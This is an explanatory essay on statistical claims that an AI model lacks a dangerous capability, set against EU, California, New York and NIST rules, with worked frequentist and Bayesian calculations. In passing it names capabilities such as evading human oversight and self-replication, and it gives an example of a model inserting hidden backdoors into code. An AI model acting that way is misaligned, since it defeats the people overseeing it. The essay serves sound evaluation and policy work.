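# Bayesian and frequentist claims that an AI model lacks a capability

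## What does it mean to say an AI model lacks a capability?

AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Typical tests check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. When a model does badly, the developer often concludes that it lacks the ability, and that conclusion can determine which precautions the company takes and which legal duties it owes. A *claim of absence* is a statement that a model's ability is below a *capability threshold*, the level at which a rule or company policy imposes extra duties.

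Statisticians have two established ways of expressing the claim that a model lacks a capability. A frequentist uses probability to describe how often something would happen over many repetitions, and so reports how rarely the tests would show this little sign of the ability if the model had it. A Bayesian can also use probability to measure how far the evidence supports a statement, and so reports how probable it is that the model lacks the ability, given the tests and what people knew about the model beforehand. The two can give a regulator different numbers from the same test results. Both need a definition of "lacks" before they can calculate anything.

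### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's *capabilities* are the things it can do when someone tries hard to get it to do them, and its *propensities* are the things it tends to do. A chatbot that turns down every request for malware has a propensity to refuse, but it may still be able to write the malware. A user might find a wording that avoids the refusals, or remove them with further training.

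The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary rulebook for companies covered by the EU's AI law, lists capabilities separately from propensities. The capabilities include offensive hacking, acquiring weapons, evading human oversight and self-replication. The propensities include discriminatory bias, lawlessness and a tendency to make things up. A third list covers *affordances*, which are what a model's surroundings give it, such as tools and computing power.

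The line between skill and tendency is not sharp. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers no precise way to draw it and instead uses a working definition, in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on how high the model will score on some measure of harm in a particular setting. The evaluator picks the measure, such as how many hidden backdoors a model slips into a company's code each month, and builds a proxy task that resembles the real one. The evaluator then uses prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort to bring out the model's best performance on the proxy task, a process called *elicitation*, and extrapolates from the result to the original measure. Under this definition, saying that a model lacks a capability is a claim about the best it can do, not about how it ordinarily behaves.

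Unreliable models are hard to classify because Samwald and colleagues count "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity. A model that completes an intrusion in three of a hundred attempts could therefore be described as capable but unreliable, or as having very little capability. The choice shouldn't matter much for a claim that the model lacks the capability, because if the testers elicited its best performance, a 3% success rate is the most it can achieve.

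### "Cannot" and "rarely succeeds"

Language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, so a model may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. The natural measure is the *success rate* p, the chance that the model succeeds on one attempt.

Taken literally, "the model cannot do this" means that p is zero, which no finite amount of testing could establish. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will, more often than not, fail 60 attempts in a row, and those results would be indistinguishable from those of a model that always fails. A workable rule therefore sets a *tolerated rate*, p0, the highest success rate at which the model still counts as lacking the capability. The dispute is then whether p is above or below p0.

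The tolerated success rate depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the person making it, so statistics cannot determine it. At a success rate of 5%, a user needs 20 attempts on average to get one success, and someone with a script may be able to make hundreds in an afternoon. The same 5% is far less useful to an attacker if each failure alerts the defenders or ruins a batch of expensive material.

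One genuine success shows that a model can do the task, because a model with a success rate of zero would never succeed. A success isn't genuine if, for example, the model found the answer in the test files. Failures only limit how high the success rate could plausibly be. A rate of 10% is still plausible after ten failures in a row but not after a thousand, and no number of failures can rule out every rate above zero.

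If a rule allows some successes, a single success doesn't settle whether the model has exceeded the limit. One success in 60 attempts is under 2%, and the true rate could well be below 5%. That result refutes "the model cannot do it" but is consistent with "the model succeeds less than 5% of the time". A developer who has published the stronger claim and a regulator who applies the weaker one could look at the same success and disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

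### The running example: 60 attempts, no successes

Suppose a law imposes extra requirements on any model that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts at a dangerous task, such as taking over a simulated company network from start to finish. A developer runs 60 independent attempts. The model starts each one with no memory of the others, and the same scoring rule applies throughout. The model fails all 60, and the developer tells the regulator that the model falls below the threshold.

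A frequentist would put the claim like this: if the model's success rate were above 5%, a run of 60 failures would seldom happen.

A Bayesian would say the model's success rate is probably below 5%, given the 60 failures and what people knew about it beforehand.

The frequentist sentence describes the test. It doesn't give a probability that the capability is absent, although readers very often think it does. The Bayesian sentence does give one, and a regulator would probably prefer it, but that probability depends on "what people knew beforehand", which statisticians call the *prior*. Two competent analysts with different priors can report different probabilities from the same 60 failures.

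The 5% and the 60 are invented, because current laws on dangerous capabilities contain no such figures.

### European law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a claim that a model lacks a capability has an unusually direct legal effect. The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, apply to those "with systemic risk". A model enters that class mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.

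Because capability is hard to measure directly, the legislators added a legal presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps on a computer) has high-impact capabilities. This presumption appears in the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. In the explanatory passage on the Commission's *Recital 111* page, they wrote that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of what models can do.

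The company that puts the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, can try to rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, so if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them and the model stays in the class.

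The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) detail what counts as evidence. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it must supply the evidence. It should submit whatever it has on the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including "actual or forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". A scaling analysis fits a curve to the results of smaller or earlier models and extends it to the new one, so forecasts from scaling laws count as evidence. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

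The timetable would make it hard to exclude forecasts. Providers have to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins, and if the estimate crosses the threshold, the two-week period starts before there is a finished model to test. The developer in the running example could therefore file its claim of absence before making the first of its 60 attempts, based only on trends and design details. Without results, a frequentist would have no data to test and a Bayesian would have only a prior.

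The provider's arguments succeed only if they are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the case is harder to make for a model at ten times the threshold than for one just over it. Training compute works a little like a prior here, because it sets an expectation about capability before anyone looks at test results. But the Commission attaches no probability to that expectation, so a Bayesian would have to invent one to use it in a calculation. The guidelines also don't specify the confidence level (how rarely a method may give the wrong answer) or the tolerated rate that a frequentist would need. By contrast, the Commission wants the compute estimate to two significant figures.

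Under the guidelines, the Commission also will not accept safety measures, existing or planned, as a reason to take a model out of the class. Classification depends on capability, and a provider who shows that its model reliably refuses dangerous requests has shown a propensity instead. Nor does the Commission treat "high-impact" as a fixed level, since it expects the level to change as the most advanced models improve. A provider therefore has to show that its model is behind the leaders, whereas the developer in the running example, with 60 failures, has to show that its model's success rate is below 5% on one task. Sixty failures at network intrusion could support the provider's claim but would fall far short of establishing it.

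A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the underlying facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. Before rejecting arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. These steps affect whether a provider can contest a statistical judgement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

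Providers whose models remain in the class also need to make claims of absence. Following the Code of Practice is one way for them to demonstrate compliance, though not conclusive proof of it. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, has each signatory sort risks into measurable tiers that the signatory defines in terms of capabilities. The tiers are compulsory for four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. Every signatory therefore claims that its model has not reached at least one tier. Because signatories define the tiers, they also choose any tolerated rate, but they must justify that choice.

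The Code covers statistics in more detail than the Commission's guidelines do. Signatories must evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which covers accuracy within the test, relevance to the world outside it, and reproducibility. Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power among the ways to demonstrate accuracy. Significance concerns how easily chance could have produced a result. Power is how often a test reaches the finding it was designed to reach when that finding is true. Both are frequentist ideas, but the Code gives them only as examples and sets no level for either, so a signatory with 60 attempts could not tell from the Code whether 60 is enough.

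Other provisions of the Code would suit a Bayesian. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and they may express the estimate as a probability distribution or as a single word such as "moderate". They must also gather information from sources other than testing the model, and forecasting general trends is one suggested method. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin, and in setting it they should consider weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which means how often earlier claims of this kind turned out to be wrong. That seems like the right thing to consider, but the Code gives no method for turning it into a margin.

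The provision closest to a rule on priors concerns "similarly safe or safer" models. It lets a signatory skip independent external evaluation, among other things, for a new model that qualifies by comparison with a "safe reference model". The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, or know of any design difference likely to raise the risk materially. The new model must also not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error", although the signatory may disregard small gains that add no material risk.

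This reasoning relies on earlier models, so its strength depends on the reference model. A reference model can qualify by having passed a full risk assessment. It can also qualify by having reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025, provided that the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds for concern. A claim of absence could therefore rest on resemblance to a model that nobody tested 60 times, or at all, for the capability in question. Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide" safety margin to account for missing information about the reference model and for measurement error. They don't specify how wide the margin should be or how much weight the resemblance should have against fresh test results.

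### American law and guidance

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The statute leaves the choice of thresholds and methods to the companies and sets no confidence level, tolerated rate or rule on priors.

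SB 53 also has no equivalent of the European rebuttal. It covers models based on compute, and a developer can't get an exemption by showing that its model is weak. Claims that a model lacks a capability matter when they appear in the developer's published documents, because the statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If the developer in the running example wrote "our model cannot do this" on the basis of 60 failures, the dispute would be over whether that statement was reasonable. "In 60 attempts our model did not do this" would be much easier to defend.

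New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could hardly have complied without claiming that its model was unable to do certain things. Later amendments replaced that ban with a requirement to publish frameworks, which brought the act close to California's approach. Like California's law, the act sets no confidence level or tolerated rate and gives no instruction on using earlier models as evidence.

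The most specific statistical advice comes from voluntary guidance by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to define the aim of an evaluation, run it, and analyse and report the results. One response to the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models to argue that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. This is sound advice for someone buying an AI system, but low reliability does not show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because an unreliable model can still perform the task some of the time.

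A companion report from February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), sets out an explicit statistical model for benchmark results. According to the agency's summary, NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without making clear whether they mean *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, or *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test includes only some of the questions in that population, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

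In the running example, all 60 attempts were made on one simulated network, so they are evidence about that network. A regulator would get some evidence about network intrusion in general from one attempt at each of 60 different networks. Either test would be recorded as "60 attempts, no successes", so if a law doesn't specify which one it requires, the regulator will receive whichever is cheaper to produce.

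The NIST team also compared ways of calculating uncertainty, using 22 models and three benchmarks. A common method takes the average score and calculates a margin of error from how much the individual results vary. Another, the generalized linear mixed model, estimates an underlying ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It gives more precise estimates when its assumptions hold, but it requires more assumptions, and evaluators can check only some of them. The common method doesn't work when a model fails every attempt, which is the kind of result that matters here. Sixty failures do not vary, so the calculated margin of error is zero, and the developer appears to have proved that the success rate is exactly 0%.

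NIST mainly recommends that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Its published comparison uses 95% confidence intervals only as an illustration, and NIST proposes no confidence level at which a regulator should accept that a capability is absent. Its summary does not mention priors drawn from earlier models. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. It also excludes evaluations of AI agents carrying out long tasks with tools, such as trying to take over a company network, although many of its practices apply to these evaluations.

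## What does a frequentist test of absence show?

A frequentist test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a statement that the evaluator assumes is true and rejects only if the results would be very unlikely under it. For a claim of absence, the null hypothesis is that the capability is present, meaning that the model's success rate p is at or above the tolerated rate p0. In the running example, the evaluator assumes that the model takes over the simulated network in at least 5% of attempts, then calculates how often such a model would fail 60 times in a row.

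A model with a 5% success rate fails any one attempt with probability 0.95. If the attempts are independent, it fails all 60 with probability 0.95^60, which is 4.6%. At a success rate of 10%, that probability falls to 0.18%. A test that rarely passes a model with a 5% success rate will therefore pass a model with a higher rate even more rarely.

The evaluator has to decide in advance how improbable a result must be under the null hypothesis to reject it. This threshold is the *significance level*, α, which most fields set at 5%. Here it caps the chance of *false certification*, which means declaring a capability absent when it is present. (It is unrelated to the 5% tolerated rate.) Since 4.6% is below 5%, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and certifies the model. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International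 Conference on Machine Learning, also treats negative capability claims as one-sided tests of whether p is below a safety threshold.

### The null hypothesis carries the burden of proof

A null hypothesis stands when there is too little evidence to reject it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever needs to reject it. If the null is that the capability is present, a developer who runs only ten attempts cannot conclude that the capability is absent, even if the model fails them all, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails ten in a row 60% of the time. European law already puts the burden of proof on a provider that wants its model out of the systemic-risk class, and this choice of null puts the burden on the developer in the statistical test.

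A common mistake is to reverse the test. The evaluator assumes that the success rate is at most 5%, finds no significant evidence against that, and reports that the capability is absent. With 60 attempts, this reversed test needs seven successes to reach significance. If a model took over the network six times, twice the tolerated rate, the evaluator would still report no significant evidence of the capability. With only two attempts, one success would not be significant.

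A developer who wanted the verdict that a model lacks a capability would do best to test as little as possible. *Letter regarding “Prospective randomized trial comparing relapse rates in dogs”* criticises a veterinary trial for arguing this way and calls this "a perverse incentive".

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives a classic warning from medicine. It describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had suggested 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that its investigators considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

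AI evaluators can also be tempted to treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to the leading language models of the time and 76 others only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory work that models the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with model access completed the core tasks, against five without it, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were far lower, and the team then calculated that the trial had had only a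 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was underpowered, but their summary that the models "did not substantially increase" completion seems stronger than that interval allows.

Some regulators have dealt with the problem by reversing the null hypothesis. When simpler tests have failed to exclude a risk, the European Food Safety Authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* analyzes field studies under the starting assumption that the pesticide does harm. The practical reason, given for genetically modified crops in *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, is that this makes the people who want to demonstrate safety responsible for running well-replicated experiments with enough statistical power.

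### From 60 failures to an upper bound

An evaluator can report more than a pass. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest success rate that the results don't rule out at the chosen significance level. With zero successes in n attempts, the bound U is the rate at which a clean run would have probability α:

(1 − U)^n = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 60 attempts and α = 5%, U is 4.87%. This is below 5%, so the claim passes.

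When the model succeeds at least once, the bound is the success rate at which that many successes or fewer would have probability α. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which statisticians call exact because it uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. It still works when every attempt fails, unlike the common margin of error, which shrinks to zero. For one success in 60 attempts, the observed rate is under 2%, but the bound is about 7.7%, so the claim fails. A model with a 5% success rate would succeed at most once in 60 attempts 19% of the time, which is too often to rule out that rate.

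A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the 95% bound after n failures at about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − U) is close to −U when U is small. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials. For 60 attempts, the rule gives 5.0%, which is not below the threshold.

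Other conventions also change the result. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, so its upper limit for 60 failures is 6.0%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses 99% confidence, where a one-sided bound for 60 failures would be 7.4%. A law that specified only "95% confidence" would leave the developer's pass or failure open to dispute.

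To plan a test, the evaluator finds the smallest n for which (1 − p0)^n ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0). At α = 5%, certifying a success rate below 5% takes 59 attempts, all failures. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

These numbers are large compared with current practice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) looked at eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a popular suite, has 520. If a model produces nothing harmful on any of the 520, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That result is useful for a common type of harm but nearly worthless for a rare and catastrophic one, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would still produce nothing harmful on such a test 59% of the time.

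A small sample can also pass the test if the tolerance is loose. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms across 20 components of an AI evaluation system, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on the false alarm rate. It declares safety confirmed because it had set its tolerance at 20%. Its finer breakdown, with no false alarms in 54, lowers the bound to 5.4%, slightly too high to pass at a 5% tolerance.

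An upper bound on a model's success rate is easy to overstate once it is called incapability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the rule of three to define a task as beyond a model if the model fails it 128 times out of 128. The bound is then about 2.3%, yet the paper describes success on such a task as "effectively a zero-probability event". But in the paper's own example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the whole task in 0.24% of attempts. It would probably fail all 128 attempts, but it would succeed several times in a few thousand.

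### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes the method. If evaluators used it on many models, the bound would fall below the true success rate in at most 5% of those uses. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of lacking the capability, because the calculation gives the probability of 60 failures if the model has the capability, which differs from the probability that the model has the capability given 60 failures.

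Suppose the evaluator runs the test on a model already known to succeed 10% of the time. About once in 560 tests, it will fail all 60 attempts. The 95% bound, correctly calculated, will still be 4.87%, but the probability that the capability is absent will be zero. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same zero-event formula for a detector of AI-written text, warns that the formula does not give a posterior probability. To get one, the evaluator would need a prior, which the frequentist method omits by design.

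The bound is also for a single attempt, while an attacker may make many. A model with a true success rate of 4.87% would have a 95% chance of at least one success in another 60 attempts. For tasks with several stages, the risk also depends on how much progress a failure erases. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-stage task on which an AI agent has failed all ten attempts at every stage. They calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The number is at least 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

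### Power and the weak model that fails the test

Limiting the chance of false certification protects the public, but it doesn't guarantee that a harmless model will pass. A rule that allows no successes has little power (the chance of certifying absence when the capability is absent) unless the true success rate is close to zero. A model with a success rate of 1%, a fifth of the legal limit, would fail all 60 attempts, and so be certified, only 55% of the time.

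More attempts help, because the evaluator can then allow a few successes without raising the risk of false certification. These are the smallest tests that certify a rate below 5% with one and four successes allowed, next to the running example:

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if true rate is 5% | If 2% | If 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.6% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 44% | 76% |
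| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 70% | 96% |

A developer confident that its model never succeeds would choose the shortest test, but a developer that expects an occasional lucky success would do better to run 181 attempts.

Very small tests have no power at all. A test of twenty attempts can't certify a success rate below 5%, whatever the model's true rate, because the upper bound is 13.9% even if every attempt fails. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculated power for published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds "implied by their accompanying policy claims". If a company never states a tolerated rate, a critic has to infer one, and the company can reply that it had a looser one in mind. The finding is a good argument for making developers state p0 before they test.

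Power can also refer to the chance of detecting a difference between two models. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. Showing that one model's rate is below 1% takes only 299 clean prompts. A test suite may therefore be large enough to certify that a new model's harm rate is below 1%, but too small to show that the model is safer than the old one.

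### When 60 attempts are worth fewer

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is reasonable for 60 fresh attempts on one simulated network. Suppose instead that the developer wants to make a claim about networks of that type, and runs ten attempts on each of six such networks. If something such as an unfamiliar firewall keeps the model out of one network, all ten attempts there will probably fail, and the last nine will add little evidence for the claim.

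The usual correction is the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per network and ρ measures how alike those attempts are, from 0 (no more alike than attempts on different networks) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 60 attempts have an *effective sample size* of about 32. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each network have its own success rate. Under that model, with the same ρ, 60 attempts with no successes give a bound of about 7.0%, so the claim no longer passes. Under the same assumptions, a population of networks with an average success rate of 5% would yield a false certificate 12% of the time.

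The developer also cannot estimate ρ from its own results when every attempt fails, because there is no variation within or between networks to compare. The value must come from other tasks or models, or from a cautious assumption.

Developers don't always make clear what they are counting. Kaur gives an example from the model card (the published technical summary) for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. A reader can calculate a rate per prompt from this, but not per response. Counting is also a problem with human testers. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each based on the last reply, has made one attempt, so entering n = 100 in the formula would be wrong.

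### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one danger. Suppose a developer runs 60 attempts on each of ten unrelated tasks and issues a certificate for each task on which every attempt fails. If the model's true success rate were exactly 5% on all ten, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 38%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides α by the number of tests, so each task must pass at the 0.5% level. That takes 104 failures per task instead of 59, so 60 would no longer be enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version based on the Simes correction, which ranks the results and is less demanding but relies on assumptions about how the tests are related.

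Whether the developer needs a correction for multiple testing depends on what it claims. It needs no correction if it makes a single claim, "the model is below the threshold on all ten tasks", and makes it only when the model has no successes on any of them. If that claim is false, the model's success rate is at least 5% on at least one task, and the chance of seeing no successes on that task is already below 5%. The developer does need the correction if it issues ten separate certificates, each of which someone might rely on alone. Neither approach controls the error rate if the developer tests 30 tasks and tells the regulator about only ten.

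### Sequential tests

A fixed test commits the developer to a number of attempts in advance, but some early stopping is harmless. If the rule allows no successes, the developer can stop at the first one, because the test can no longer certify that the capability is absent. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves the equivalent for vaccine monitoring, where a test that stops after a set number of side effects is as powerful as the full-length version. But stopping early saves attempts only when the test will not certify absence.

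It is harder to stop a test early and conclude that the capability is absent. The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) compares two specific success rates, say 5% and 1%. After each attempt it updates a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the results so far at the first rate divided by their probability at the second. The test ends when the ratio is low enough to certify absence or high enough to give up on certifying it. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the SPRT to check whether an AI agent's pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 109, while the SPRT needs an average of 52 if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%.

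Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that an SPRT can cut the average number of trials by as much as 40% for a model that lacks the capability, without weakening the error guarantees. That is plausible in the running example. A fixed test that passes a model with a 1% success rate at least 90% of the time needs 153 attempts, with up to three successes allowed, whereas an SPRT with similar error rates needs a little over 100 on average. But no valid test, sequential or fixed, can certify absence after fewer than 59 straight failures, because a model with a 5% success rate fails 58 attempts in a row slightly more than 5% of the time.

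### Does the stopping rule matter?

Suppose the model fails 59 attempts and succeeds on the 60th. If the developer had planned to make exactly 60 attempts, the result is one success in 60, so the bound is 7.7% and the claim fails. If the developer had planned to continue until the first success, the test uses the probability that a model with a 5% success rate would take 60 or more attempts to succeed. That probability is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so the bound is 4.95% and the claim passes. The same sequence of results can therefore pass or fail depending on when the developer planned to stop.

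Bayesians regard this as a serious flaw. In their view, the evidence about the model is in the results, and the developer's intentions don't affect the model's capability. For any given success rate, the sequence of 59 failures and a success has the same probability under either plan, so a Bayesian with a given prior reaches the same posterior under both. The objection also matters in practice, because a regulator can inspect a log of attempts but not the developer's intentions. Developers often stop for reasons they never planned, such as a spent budget or a release date, and then it is unclear which calculation applies.

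Frequentists reply that the stopping rule is part of the procedure and changes how often the procedure goes wrong. Suppose a developer checks the ordinary 95% upper bound on the model's success rate after every attempt and stops as soon as it drops below 5%. The developer can certify the model after 59 attempts with no successes, after 93 with one, and so on. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the chance of a false certificate is 4.8% at attempt 59 and about 12% by attempt 181. With unlimited attempts it approaches 100%, even if the developer discloses every result. A regulator responsible for many such decisions has good reason to care how often the procedure goes wrong.

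Both sides have a point, and newer frequentist methods accommodate part of the Bayesian one. An *anytime-valid* bound keeps its error guarantee whenever the developer stops testing, and for whatever reason. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each attempt that the model's success rate is 1%, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 5%. If the rate is 5% or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. So the developer can check the gambler's total after every attempt and, if it reaches 20 dollars, certify that the rate is below 5%, with at most a 5% risk of certifying falsely.

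This flexibility requires more attempts. A run with no successes needs 73 failures instead of 59, and each success raises the number of failures needed by about 39. The developer must also choose the 1% before collecting data, so the result still depends partly on that choice.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to a related problem, bounding the chance that the next session with an AI system will reveal a type of failure nobody has yet seen. Their method lets a developer keep testing, check the bound as often as it likes, and release the system once the bound is low enough. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard estimator that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

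The simplest protection for the developer in the running example is to register its plan of 60 attempts with the regulator before starting. Without that record, the 4.87% bound depends on the developer's word that it always meant to stop at 60, and 60 failures would be 13 too few under the anytime-valid test above.

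## What does a Bayesian probability of absence show?

To get from the chance of 60 failures, if the model has the capability, to the chance that it has the capability after 60 failures, a Bayesian uses *Bayes' rule*. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false (80% is odds of 4 to 1):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

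The prior and posterior odds here are the odds that the capability is present. The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the capability is present, divided by how probable it is if the capability is absent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of absence.

Suppose for simplicity that the model's success rate is either 5% (capability present) or 1% (capability absent). A model with a 5% rate fails all 60 attempts 4.6% of the time, and one with a 1% rate fails them all 54.7% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of presence to absence is 0.084. An analyst who started at even odds now puts the probability of absence at 92%. One who started out thinking presence four times as likely as absence puts it at 75%.

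The ratio also depends on the success rate chosen to represent absence. If that rate is 4% instead of 1%, the ratio is 0.53, and 60 failures do little to distinguish a model that lacks the capability from one that has it.

### The Beta prior

A real model could have any success rate from 0 to 1, so a Bayesian spreads the prior over all of them, usually with a Beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b. The height of the curve at a success rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and the distribution's mean is a/(a+b).

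The Beta distribution is popular because updating it takes only addition. Each success multiplies the curve by p and each failure multiplies it by 1−p, so after r successes in n attempts, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). Sixty failures add 60 to b and leave a unchanged. The probability that the capability is absent is the share of the area under the curve where p is below 5%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) suggests reading the prior as an imaginary record of *a* successes in *a* + *b* earlier attempts. This makes it easier to see how much a prior contributes. The table applies three priors to the running example.

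| Prior | Imaginary record | Chance rate is below 5%, before testing | After 60 failures | Chance of a success in the next 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 success in 2 | 5% | 95.6% | 50% |
| Trend, Beta(4, 36) | 4 in 40 | 13% | 74% | 85% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 99) | 1 in 100 | 99.4% | 99.97% | 27% |

Under the uniform prior, every success rate is equally likely before testing. The resulting 95.6% probability that the rate is at most 5% is almost the same as the frequentist's 95% confidence, because the posterior probability of a rate above 5% is 0.95^61 and the frequentist error rate is 0.95^60. Someone who misreads "95% confidence" as "95% probable" is therefore roughly right if the uniform prior is reasonable. But that prior implies a 50% probability that the model would take over the network in more than half of its attempts, which few people would believe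 about a hard task before seeing any results.

The second prior is a *trend prior*, based on scaling trends or the results of earlier models. Suppose those trends suggest a success rate of about 10%. Sixty failures then raise the probability of absence from 13% to only 74%, and the developer would need 114 failures in a row to reach 95%. After sixty failures, the posterior mean is 4%, which is below the legal limit, but there is still a 26% probability that the true rate is above it.

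The optimistic prior comes from a series of weak earlier models. If the regulator requires a 95% probability of absence, this prior meets the requirement before the developer tests anything.

A few successes also do little to lower the posterior probability of absence. If the model took over the network in three of 60 attempts, exactly the tolerated rate, that probability would still be 96%. The frequentist upper bound on the success rate for the same result is about 12.4%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have three successes or fewer, and so pass, 65% of the time.

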